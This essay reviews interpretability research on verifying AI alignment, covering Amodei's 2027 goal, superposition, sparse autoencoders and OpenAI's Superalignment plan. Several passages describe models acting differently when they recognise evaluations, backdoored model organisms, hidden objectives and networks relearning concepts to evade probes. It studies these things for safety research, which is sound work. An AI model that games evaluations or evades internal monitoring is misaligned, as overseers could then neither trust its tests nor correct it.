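# Deadlines and advance predictions set by interpretability researchers for verifying AI alignment

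## What it would mean to verify alignment from inside a model

Interpretability research explains what an AI model does from its internal workings. These models are neural networks, mainly large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which turn input text into output text through billions of small arithmetic steps. A training process, rather than an engineer, determines these steps by adjusting the network's numbers until its outputs are good, so nobody can simply read off why the model gave a particular answer. This matters for alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers intended, including when they aren't watching.

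Since 2020, several interpretability researchers have predicted what their methods would show about alignment, and some have given a year. The best-known case is from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) set a goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Judging such a statement requires knowing what these methods examine and how far detecting a problem falls short of showing that there is none.

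### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Developers routinely check whether a model is aligned by putting it in made-up situations, some of which tempt it to misbehave, and counting how often it does. This works reasonably well for most faults, but not for deception. Amodei compares testing for deception to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. He allows that you can learn something from the answer, but nobody would rely on it.

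Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to get some outcome. This is the kind of deception that worries them. A poker player who bluffs because he expects it to change his opponent's beliefs is deceiving strategically, while a stick insect that misleads predators without doing anything and an opossum that plays dead by reflex are not. They leave flattery by chatbots out of scope, though it can be harmful, because developers can measure it in the outputs and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might work against the measurement.

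There is already some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that Anthropic found near-zero rates of misbehaviour when it evaluated one of its models, then examined the model's internals and found that it frequently identified the situation as an evaluation. When researchers suppressed the internal activity tied to that recognition, misbehaviour rose. Suppressing part of a network can disturb other parts too, so the rise is not a clean measure of how the model acts when it takes a situation to be real. It is still a reason not to take the near-zero figure at face value.

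Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested, and how well it can tell test data from real use when asked. A model that tells them apart easily but never mentions it would be the difficult case. FAR.AI, a research organisation, makes the general point in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that relying on behavioural evaluations of alignment requires trusting that models cannot game them.

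Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains the appeal of looking inside a model in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). The argument is that a sophisticated deceptive system could imitate aligned behaviour perfectly, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. Nanda used to believe that this made interpretability the route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks the argument identifies the deep flaws in behavioural testing but omits the question of whether interpretability has flaws just as deep.

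### What there is to look at

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and passes on one number. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that detects cars: it puts out a high number when there are wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top.

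A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a toy network of three neurons might produce the activations 0.8, 0 and 0.35 for text about cats.

It would be convenient if every neuron stood for one thing. But the same image network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing much in common. So researchers look for features: directions or patterns across many neurons, each standing for one concept that a person can understand. Astral Codex Ten's illustration has neurons 1 and 2 firing together for cat, 1 and 3 for chair, and 2 and 3 for bread, so that no neuron means anything alone. (The hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them goes by the name of superposition.)

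A circuit is a group of connected features that carry out a step of a model's computation. In Amodei's account, when a user asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" then together trigger "Austin".

A linear probe is a more modest tool, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. The simplest version averages the activations for many inputs about cats and uses the result, here (0.8, 0, 0.35), as the cat direction. The researcher then computes the cosine similarity between that direction and the activations for a new input, where 1 means the same direction. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) score about 0.99, so the probe classifies the input as being about cats. Activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score about 0.10, so it does not. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic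 built a probe of this general kind for evaluation awareness and ran it on its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, where it indicated that the model was aware of a test between 8 and 17 percent of the time.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, points out that a probe can find only a concept that somebody already thought to look for and could define well enough to label examples. Probes also pick up correlations, so the network may not use the direction a probe finds.

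White-box methods, such as probes, read a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists the prefill attack as a black-box method. In this attack, an auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue, hoping it will disclose something it would otherwise conceal.

To test any of these tools, researchers need a model with a known flaw, so they make one, called a model organism. Smith and colleagues mention one trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice.

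### Explaining, detecting, verifying

People discussing interpretability and safety often conflate three aims that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose, for example, that the people examining the Alice model know nothing about Alice.

Explaining starts from a behaviour that has already been observed. For example, a user called Alice complains about a wrong answer, and a researcher traces the computation from her name to the error. This can be hard, but the researcher knows where to begin.

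Detecting means finding a flaw that nobody has reported. The examiners try questions under different names, or run a probe for false statements and see when it fires. They need only one hit to detect a flaw. If a flaw appears only under the name Alice and there are 10,000 first names in use, trying 100 at random gives them a 1 percent chance of finding it. If they try all 10,000, they will find it.

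Verifying alignment means showing that the model has no serious flaw of this sort at all. Suppose that examiners try all 10,000 names on another model and every answer is right. A single wrong answer would have proved that a flaw exists, but the right answers rule out only the names themselves as triggers. The trigger could still be a name on a particular day of the year, which already makes 3.65 million combinations, or a phrase, a programming language, or the absence of any sign of a test.

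After 10,000 independent tests with no failure, an examiner can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 300 failures daily. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, undermines that assumption.

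Someone who could read the whole network could look for any computation that ends in a deliberately false answer, and find the one that depends on "Alice" without having to guess the trigger. A full reading could also support the claim, described by Sharkey and colleagues, that "there exists no mechanisms that would cause the model to deliberately behave undesirably". They think this strong claim needs substantial progress both in splitting networks into parts and in describing what the parts do. Weaker claims might be possible sooner. If researchers could identify every component, even rough descriptions might show that none has to do with biological weapons. This is the hope behind enumeration, the listing of every feature in a model.

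Verifying alignment from inside a model would mean checking every part of it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda asks how anyone could tell that they hadn't missed the deceptive circuit, and whether they would need to understand 90 percent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. In a network with a million features, understanding 99.99 percent leaves a hundred unread, and a rule about one name might need only a few. One commenter on the post replied that if you understand 99.9 percent of a model, you can run that part and leave out the rest, including the deception. Another agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain.

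The difficulty shows up even with a single neuron. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in their image network detect curves. Among other tests, they looked at which images make the neurons fire, rotated those images, and rebuilt the detector with weights they set by hand. Yet they conceded that their arguments did not fully exclude some rare second kind of image that also makes the neurons fire. That possibility hardly matters for studying curves, but an auditor would care about such a rare case in a neuron suspected of taking part in deception.

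Audits of whole models have the same problem. According to *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing tools, Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in 2025 in which four teams examined a model with a concealed objective, and three found it. That is a good result for detection, but if the fourth team had been the only auditor, it would have honestly reported finding nothing, even though the model had a hidden objective.

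A mathematical proof would verify a property of a model for every input in a stated range. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have, with great difficulty, proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer network on an artificial task. They say that proving interesting properties of large general models is well beyond what the field can do.

Two further obstacles apply to detection as well as verification. First, a check is useful only while it stays independent of training. Amodei wants interpretability to work like the hidden test set in machine learning, which developers keep out of training so that they can measure a model's performance accurately. If developers train a model against a probe, the model may just learn to evade it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a network penalised for activations along the direction that originally represented "cat". The network can learn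 to store "cat" along a different direction. Second, researchers need labelled examples to test a detector. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough examples that can be confidently labelled as strategic deception or as honesty. The Alice model probably doesn't qualify, because it gives wrong answers to Alice much as an opossum plays dead. A detector that catches it might not catch a model that deceives strategically, as a poker player does.

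### Five questions for an advance statement

Someone who says what interpretability will achieve may be stating a goal they are aiming for, a forecast of what they expect, or a commitment to do it. People confuse these, but the difference determines what a miss means. A laboratory that misses its goal has fallen short, a forecaster whose predicted event doesn't happen needs to explain why, and someone who doesn't meet a commitment has broken a promise. Amodei's essay explicitly presents its 2027 target as a goal. It also contains a forecast with a much later date. He writes that he "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years.

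Whichever it is, five questions bring out how far anyone could check it:

1. Is the outcome defined?
2. Is there a date?
3. Who judges it, and by what measure?
4. Did the speaker give a confidence?
5. Does anything follow from a miss?

The main difficulty is defining terms like "reliable". Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor black-box methods offer high reliability against superintelligence, but he adds in a footnote that he isn't sure how to define it, and suggests "maybe" a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Few people offer even a tentative definition. Measurement is nearly as difficult. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that interpretability researchers had no shared sense of how to evaluate their results. Some wanted benchmarks, while others wanted studies of whether the tools help users.

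A hypothetical prediction might read, "We expect that by the end of 2028 we will be able to tell, nine times out of ten, whether a model is lying from its activations."

The forecast has a date, 2029, but is otherwise weaker than it sounds. "Lying" presumably means stating something the model itself believes to be false. But Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, in which case an apparent lie may be honest, and they think it unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as lying. "Nine times out of ten" is a bigger problem, because a tool could meet that standard and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one statement in a thousand is a lie, and the tool catches 90 percent of lies and clears 90 percent of honest statements. Out of a million statements, it would flag 900 lies and 99,900 honest statements, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred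 would be right. The laboratory could still announce success. It names no outside judge, gives no probability for what it "expects", and sets no consequence for missing the date.

A checkable forecast might be that by 31 December 2028, an outside auditor will give a laboratory's team 20 models, ten of them secretly trained to lie about one subject, and the team will sort at least 18 correctly using only activations. The laboratory would put the probability of success at 70 percent and commit to not citing evidence from activations in any release decision during 2029 if the team fails. Random guessing would pass this test about once in 5,000 attempts, so a pass would be unlikely to be luck. The test would still only measure whether the team can detect lies that the auditor planted.

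## 2020 to 2023: the hope of listing every feature in a network

Interpretability researchers set no well-known deadlines between 2020 and 2023. They were still working out whether a neural network has parts that a person could list. Some argued that a complete list would let a developer say that a model never does certain things. Much of the later confidence about verifying alignment came from that argument.

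### Three speculative claims

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made three claims in *Zoom In*. The first was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions in the activations. The second was that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

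Olah and colleagues described these claims as "deliberately speculative" and took as their model Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept that cells are the basic unit of living things and that they are both separate entities and building blocks, but his third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it was worth stating a claim strongly even if it might turn out to be as wrong as Schwann's third.

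They called claims about circuits "very much falsifiable", and this is correct, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. In the image network they studied, simpler curve detectors excite more complex ones with a similar orientation and inhibit those facing the opposite way. If a researcher set a complex detector's exciting weights to zero and it still responded to curves as before, the explanation would be wrong.

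The claim about features is harder to refute. Olah and colleagues based it on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, and they already knew that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. These neurons didn't contradict the claim, which was about directions, because another direction in the same layer might still represent a single concept. A researcher who fails to find such a direction may not have looked in the right place.

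They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality, mainly that two kinds of simple detector appeared in several image networks. If universality were false, they thought researchers could still study a handful of important models one by one and hope that they "stop changing every year". Anyone who wanted to certify new models at each release would then have a lot of work to do each time.

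The circuits researchers could test this way were also tiny, often with fewer than a dozen features. Olah and colleagues wrote that "with sufficient effort" it seemed possible to break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about circuits, but they had not done this for any model.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Neurons with several meanings were the main obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues found a network that had a clean car detector in one layer but spread "car" over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. They named this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still tell which one is there.

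For example, a network might have to store three concepts (dog, car and boat) in two neurons. Each concept gets a direction, spaced evenly around a circle, so that dog is (1, 0), car is (−0.5, 0.87) and boat is (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are present, the network adds their directions. To read a concept back, it multiplies the two neuron values by that concept's direction, adds the results and applies a ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero.

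| Concepts present | Neuron values | Read back as dog, car, boat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single concept perfectly. It recovers two at once at half strength, and three cancel out, giving the same result as an empty image. Whether overlapping is worthwhile depends on how rare the concepts are. If each appears independently in one image out of 100, two or more appear together in about 3 images out of 10,000, whereas a network that left out boats would be wrong about one image in 100. If each appears in half of all images, half of the images contain at least two, so overlapping is a poor choice.

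Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement by itself. They trained small networks on artificial data with known features, to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. One network had 20 features and five dimensions. When the features were always active, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When they were active less often, it stored more of them by letting them overlap, which a version without the ReLU never did.

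Networks could also compute with overlapping features. Without superposition, computing the absolute value of one number takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 numbers. Elhage and colleagues trained a 40-neuron network on 100 numbers, and when few of them were active at a time, it handled more than 20, with some error. They thought it "very unclear" how much of this applied to real networks, where the evidence was indirect. In 2026, researchers were still arguing over whether they had understood superposition correctly.

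### The argument for a complete list

Elhage and colleagues, whose co-authors included Dario Amodei, wanted confidence that a model will never do things like "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". They wrote that it was unclear how anyone might show this, but they thought a full list of features was a promising tool. With the steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. A network does all its computing with features and the weights that connect them.
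2. Researchers list every feature.
3. They can now make statements about all the features in the network, instead of only those they happen to have found.
4. Deliberate deception would need a circuit built from those features.
5. If the features form no such circuit, the model doesn't deliberately deceive.

A full list would also help with problems that nobody has thought of, which is where linear probes fall short.

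Superposition makes it hard to list every feature in a network. If every neuron stood for one concept, researchers could go through the neurons one at a time and know when they had finished. When features overlap, researchers can't count features by counting neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method of listing all features a "solution to superposition".

They claimed only that a full list would be "a significant step towards" saying that certain circuits don't exist. In a footnote, they conceded that finding no deception feature isn't quite the goal, because a model that understands the world has to represent bad behaviour too. For example, it needs some concept of lying to summarise a crime novel. They suggested that a subtler claim might be possible, such as "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z".

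### Where the argument has gaps

Even this subtler claim holds only if harmful behaviour uses features that an auditor would recognise as harmful. Suppose a bank's chatbot has a feature for customers over 75, one for large savings and one for recommending the bank's own expensive fund. Each has ordinary, innocent uses. But a circuit that connects the first two to the third amounts to a scheme for overcharging old people, even though no feature in the list would be called "exploitation".

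So researchers also have to examine the connections between features. A thousand features make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Researchers wouldn't need to check every combination, since the weights show which features affect each other, and many connections may be too weak to matter. The list of features makes it possible to read the circuits, but the conclusion comes from that reading.

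Strategic deception may be easier to catch than the bank's scheme. To cause a false belief on purpose, a model presumably has to represent what is true and what the other person believes, so an auditor could look for features that represent these things. Finding them would narrow the search, but a good teacher has to represent the same things, so the auditor would still have to work out how the model uses them.

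Checking that a list of features is complete is harder. Researchers can rebuild a layer's activations from the list and measure how much is missing, but they average this error over many inputs, so a rare feature barely affects it. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models know about some of them, though they presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read. If a dangerous feature were active on one token in a billion, a sample of 8 billion tokens would contain about eight examples, and leaving the feature out would make almost no difference to the measured error.

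The same problem is worse for inputs that nobody has collected. A network's weights stay the same whatever the input, so a conclusion read entirely from the weights would hold for every input. But researchers who find features by recording activations on a collection of texts will miss any feature that responds only to a phrase absent from those texts. They also name features after the examples they see, and a feature that looks like "legal language" in the sample might respond to something else outside it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that useful statements about safety need explanations that hold for the full range of inputs and beyond it, and they doubted that descriptions valid only for narrow kinds of input would be enough.

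In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note from May 2023, Chris Olah called the contents "extremely speculative and uncertain" and asked readers to treat them like ideas from a colleague (Olah, 2023). He described listing every feature as a "north star" for Anthropic's research, with "a significant chance of not working".

Olah also explained why claims like "a model will never lie" don't fit the usual methods of machine learning. Those methods deal with average performance on a known range of inputs, while safety depends on the worst case on unfamiliar ones. He thought it might help a little that only "deliberate" failures matter, but found it very unclear how to define those. He saw a possible path if researchers solved both superposition and the problem of analysing very large networks, since a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over".

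This is a hope with no date and no checkable claim, and Olah didn't present it as anything more. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a much larger aim for the field, to "completely specify a neural network's computation", perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (a program written for people to read).

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

Elhage and colleagues had suggested that researchers could build networks without superposition, find the overlapping features after training, or do some of both. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that Anthropic had tried all three approaches and given up on the first. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but the neurons still had several meanings.

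They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four concepts, A to D, come up equally often and never together, and each determines the next word. Training reduces the network's loss, which here is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the correct word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network is certain of A's word and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Even without superposition, then, a neuron might stand for several concepts, which undermines the idea that researchers could simply go through the neurons.

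They had more success with finding features after training, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that learns to copy the activations of the first one. It has to write each set of activations *x* as a combination of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, with a strength *f* for each:

copy of *x* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a fixed offset. The autoencoder calculates each strength from the activations, using learned weights *w* and a learned threshold *c*:

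*fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · (*x* − *b*) + *cᵢ*)

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over billions of activations:

loss = (distance between *x* and its copy)² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part rewards an accurate copy. The second part penalizes the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The researchers choose λ to set how much the penalty counts. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and huge directions.

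The dog, car and boat example shows why the penalty is necessary. The activations (1, 0) equal dog at strength 1, but they also equal dog at strength 2 plus car and boat at strength 1 each, because the extra parts cancel. Both descriptions reproduce the activations perfectly, but their total strengths are 1 and 4, so the penalty favors the simpler one. The penalty also distorts the copy slightly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when dog has a strength of 0.95 instead of 1.

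For this problem, Bricken and colleagues also tried several algorithms more powerful than an autoencoder, but worried that these could extract features the network itself has no means of using. An autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers, and it easily handles enormous amounts of data. They credit Sharkey and others with focusing on autoencoders earlier.

### Testing the method on 512 neurons

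Bricken and colleagues applied it to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, which they called the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". They trained autoencoders on activations from 8 billion tokens to produce lists of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one list of 4,096 most closely. In that list, 168 features were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. They left both groups out of the later analysis.

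One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages other than English. Bricken and colleagues say they chose this example because it was easy to analyse.

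"Towards Monosemanticity" tested typical features by having one author score 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The sample included weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons appear to have a single meaning when only their strong activations are checked. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant that he couldn't guess what the neurons stood for. The paper considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, so at least half of the feature ranges passed. The difference is large, but the threshold was subjective and the only human judge was an author. In another test, Claude read descriptions of features and neurons and picked out the words they made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

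Some checks made it less likely that the features were produced by the method itself. When they randomly shuffled the model's weights and ran the autoencoder again, many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and they couldn't make much sense of the others. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point. Each feature in the first had a counterpart in the second, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This supports universality only in what they call its most minimal form, since the two models had the same design and training data.

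The feature lists in "Towards Monosemanticity" were incomplete. The paper measured how much worse the model's predictions became when the autoencoder's copy replaced the layer's real activations. The list of 4,096 features recovered 79 percent of what the layer contributes, and the largest list recovered 94.5 percent. The paper warns readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt", partly because each further gain was expected to require more and more features. Even the largest list could easily miss a rare feature that matters to an auditor.

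The experiment also raised doubts about whether a complete list exists. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three did: one mainly to letters, one mainly to digits and one to strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, many more did. Bricken and colleagues suspected that asking for the "correct number of features" might not make sense.

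They weren't very troubled by this, since a short list might cover the same things as a long one in less detail. A short list is fine for an overview of a model, but the detail could be crucial for an audit. Someone with only the short list wouldn't learn that the model recognises text hidden in base64. But nobody had thought to look for this ability, so it is a good example of what a list can reveal that a probe can't.

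Features can also interact through the text that the model writes, which complicates the search for harmful circuits. For example, one feature responds to words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely. A second feature responds to the underscore and makes another word in capitals more likely, so together they produce names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Bricken and colleagues suggested that other training methods might produce features that adapt to work together this way. An auditor who traced only the connections inside the network would miss such a combination.

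### "Engineering rather than science"

Anthropic announced the paper to general readers in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. The company wrote that the next challenge was to scale up from the small model in the paper to far larger and more complicated ones, and that for the first time it felt that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". On 8 October, four days after the paper appeared, the blogger Willison (2023) wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made "a major breakthrough".

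The statement describes the state of the field, rather than setting a goal or making a commitment. It implies a forecast that money and engineering effort will now bring most of the progress. Anthropic answered none of the five questions that decide whether anyone could check a forecast. "Interpreting" a large model might mean describing some of its features or understanding everything it does. Anthropic also gave no date, no measure or outside judge, no probability beyond the word "feel", and no consequence for being wrong.

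The engineering problem was real. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each neuron, applied to a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model. But they also listed scientific problems. They had found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark" in recognising good features. They also wrote that even a complete solution to superposition would leave another fundamental barrier, turning knowledge of millions of small parts into an understanding of the whole model.

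The statement would be shown to be wrong if laboratories built the enormous autoencoders and then couldn't tell whether the features were the right ones or what was missing, because the main obstacle would then have been scientific. Anthropic published its first results from a full-size model in 2024.

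## 2023 to 2026: OpenAI's four-year plan and automated interpretability

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023, three months before Anthropic's October announcement. In it, OpenAI announced a new team that would try to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". By superintelligence it meant AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI dedicated 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort.

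OpenAI trained its models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and it expected this to stop working once the models were much smarter than the judges. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, summarises the team's plan for aligning a superintelligence as building a trustworthy AI that does alignment research about as well as a human, "and then using it to solve the rest of the problem". Leike said later that nobody knew how to align something vastly smarter than people, but aligning the next generation of models was a substantially easier problem.

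### The job given to interpretability

The plan depended on the first automated researcher being trustworthy. If it secretly had other aims, it could pass them on to every system it helped to align. OpenAI therefore wanted to train it with methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, then validate the result and finally test the whole procedure.

OpenAI planned to validate alignment with two automated searches, one for problematic behaviour and one for "problematic internals", which it called automated interpretability. To test the procedure, the team would deliberately train misaligned models, which researchers would now call model organisms, and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. Because the team would know which models were misaligned, it could have scored how well the search through internals identified them.

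OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that models might become able to detect and undermine supervision during training. Searching such a model's behaviour for problems would work poorly, so searching its internals would matter most in that case.

### Could anyone check the goal?

The goal has a deadline, 5 July 2027, and, unusually, OpenAI couldn't meet it simply by declaring success. In another footnote, the company wrote that part of solving the problem is to "convince the machine learning and safety community" of the solution.

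But OpenAI didn't explain how anyone would know that this community was convinced. For example, it's unclear from the footnote whether OpenAI would meet its goal if, in July 2027, most machine learning researchers accepted its solution but most safety researchers didn't. The goal is also ambiguous, because OpenAI wrote in its opening lines of solving "this problem" and further down of solving the problem's "core technical challenges". OpenAI could claim to have solved the core technical challenges while critics reasonably denied that it had solved the whole problem.

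OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success wasn't guaranteed. It described itself as optimistic but gave no probability of success. If it fell short of very high confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately", but it didn't offer to delay or stop anything.

OpenAI set no separate target for interpretability. It didn't say what share of the deliberately misaligned models the search through model internals should catch, or how large a model the search should work on.

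OpenAI committed to providing the computing power, but its wording was loose in ways that later mattered. "20% of the compute we've secured to date" fixed the amount as of July 2023. If OpenAI had ten times as much by 2027, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the total. OpenAI would provide it "over the next four years", which might mean a fifth of those chips throughout, or a fixed total that it could provide mostly at the end. It also promised the computing power to "this effort", to which it expected many teams to contribute, so work outside the new team might count. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

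### One model explains another's neurons

OpenAI already had a first version of automated interpretability. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. People had previously done this by examining neurons one at a time, which is impractical for networks with billions of parameters.

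The method has three steps, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* also sets out:

1. Explain. GPT-4 reads passages of text marked with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short explanation such as "legal terms".
2. Simulate. GPT-4 gets the explanation without the activity, and predicts how active the neuron would be on each token.
3. Compare. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

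Here is an invented neuron on a single short sentence, with two rival explanations. A real score uses many more tokens.

| | The | judge | dismissed | the | appeal | today | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "legal terms" | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Simulated from "verbs" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The first simulation gets every non-zero value wrong but still scores 0.99, because correlation depends on the pattern of values, not their scale. The second correctly predicts that the neuron responds to "dismissed", but it misses the two stronger responses and scores 0.

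Bills and colleagues ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI reported in its post of the same title that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, about one neuron in 300. The vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting, and GPT-4 explained many interesting neurons poorly.

A low score can have several causes. GPT-4 may have explained the neuron badly, and its explanations were worse than those people wrote. It may have simulated the neuron badly from a good explanation. Or the neuron may have several unrelated meanings that no short explanation could cover. Better explainers would help with the first two causes, and OpenAI found that the average score rose with the ability of the model writing the explanations. It forecast that future models would do better. But the technique worked less well on larger models, so the forecast is of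 limited use unless explainers improve faster than models become harder to explain.

### What a high score leaves out

A score of 0.8 means that GPT-4 can use the explanation to predict most of the neuron's strong activity on the sampled text. The score gives little information about weak activity, where a neuron's other meanings often appear.

OpenAI also pointed out that the method explains when a neuron is active, but not what effect the activity has. A neuron that responds to full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences. The method doesn't explain why the neuron responds either, so a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on unfamiliar text.

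*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested these explanations in two stricter ways. The first test treats an explanation such as "legal terms" as a claim that the neuron responds to all legal text and to nothing else. The second treats it as a causal claim. If the neuron carries the concept of law, changing its activity should change how the model handles legal text. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

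That is a serious problem for a method meant to validate an automated researcher, because an auditor can't tell whether a circuit produces deception without knowing what its parts do. In May 2023 OpenAI wrote that it still had "a long way to go" before these techniques could reveal behaviour like dishonesty. Two months later it made automated interpretability one of its checks on a system that would then align superintelligence.

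### The end of the team

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the ten-month-old Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

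Leike's account is first-hand evidence that the team was short of compute. It's harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because on the most generous reading of the announcement, a team that had received very little after ten months might still have been due a great deal in 2026. OpenAI could easily have prevented the dispute by publishing a figure for each year.

Disbanding the team removed the people whose job was to meet the goal, but it didn't formally end the goal, which OpenAI had announced as the company's own.

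Interpretability work continued without the team. In June 2024 OpenAI published a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, as Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* reported. Some OpenAI researchers later defended the aim of understanding networks completely. OpenAI probably came closest to finding "problematic internals" in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). It trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, and the model became unethical on unrelated subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

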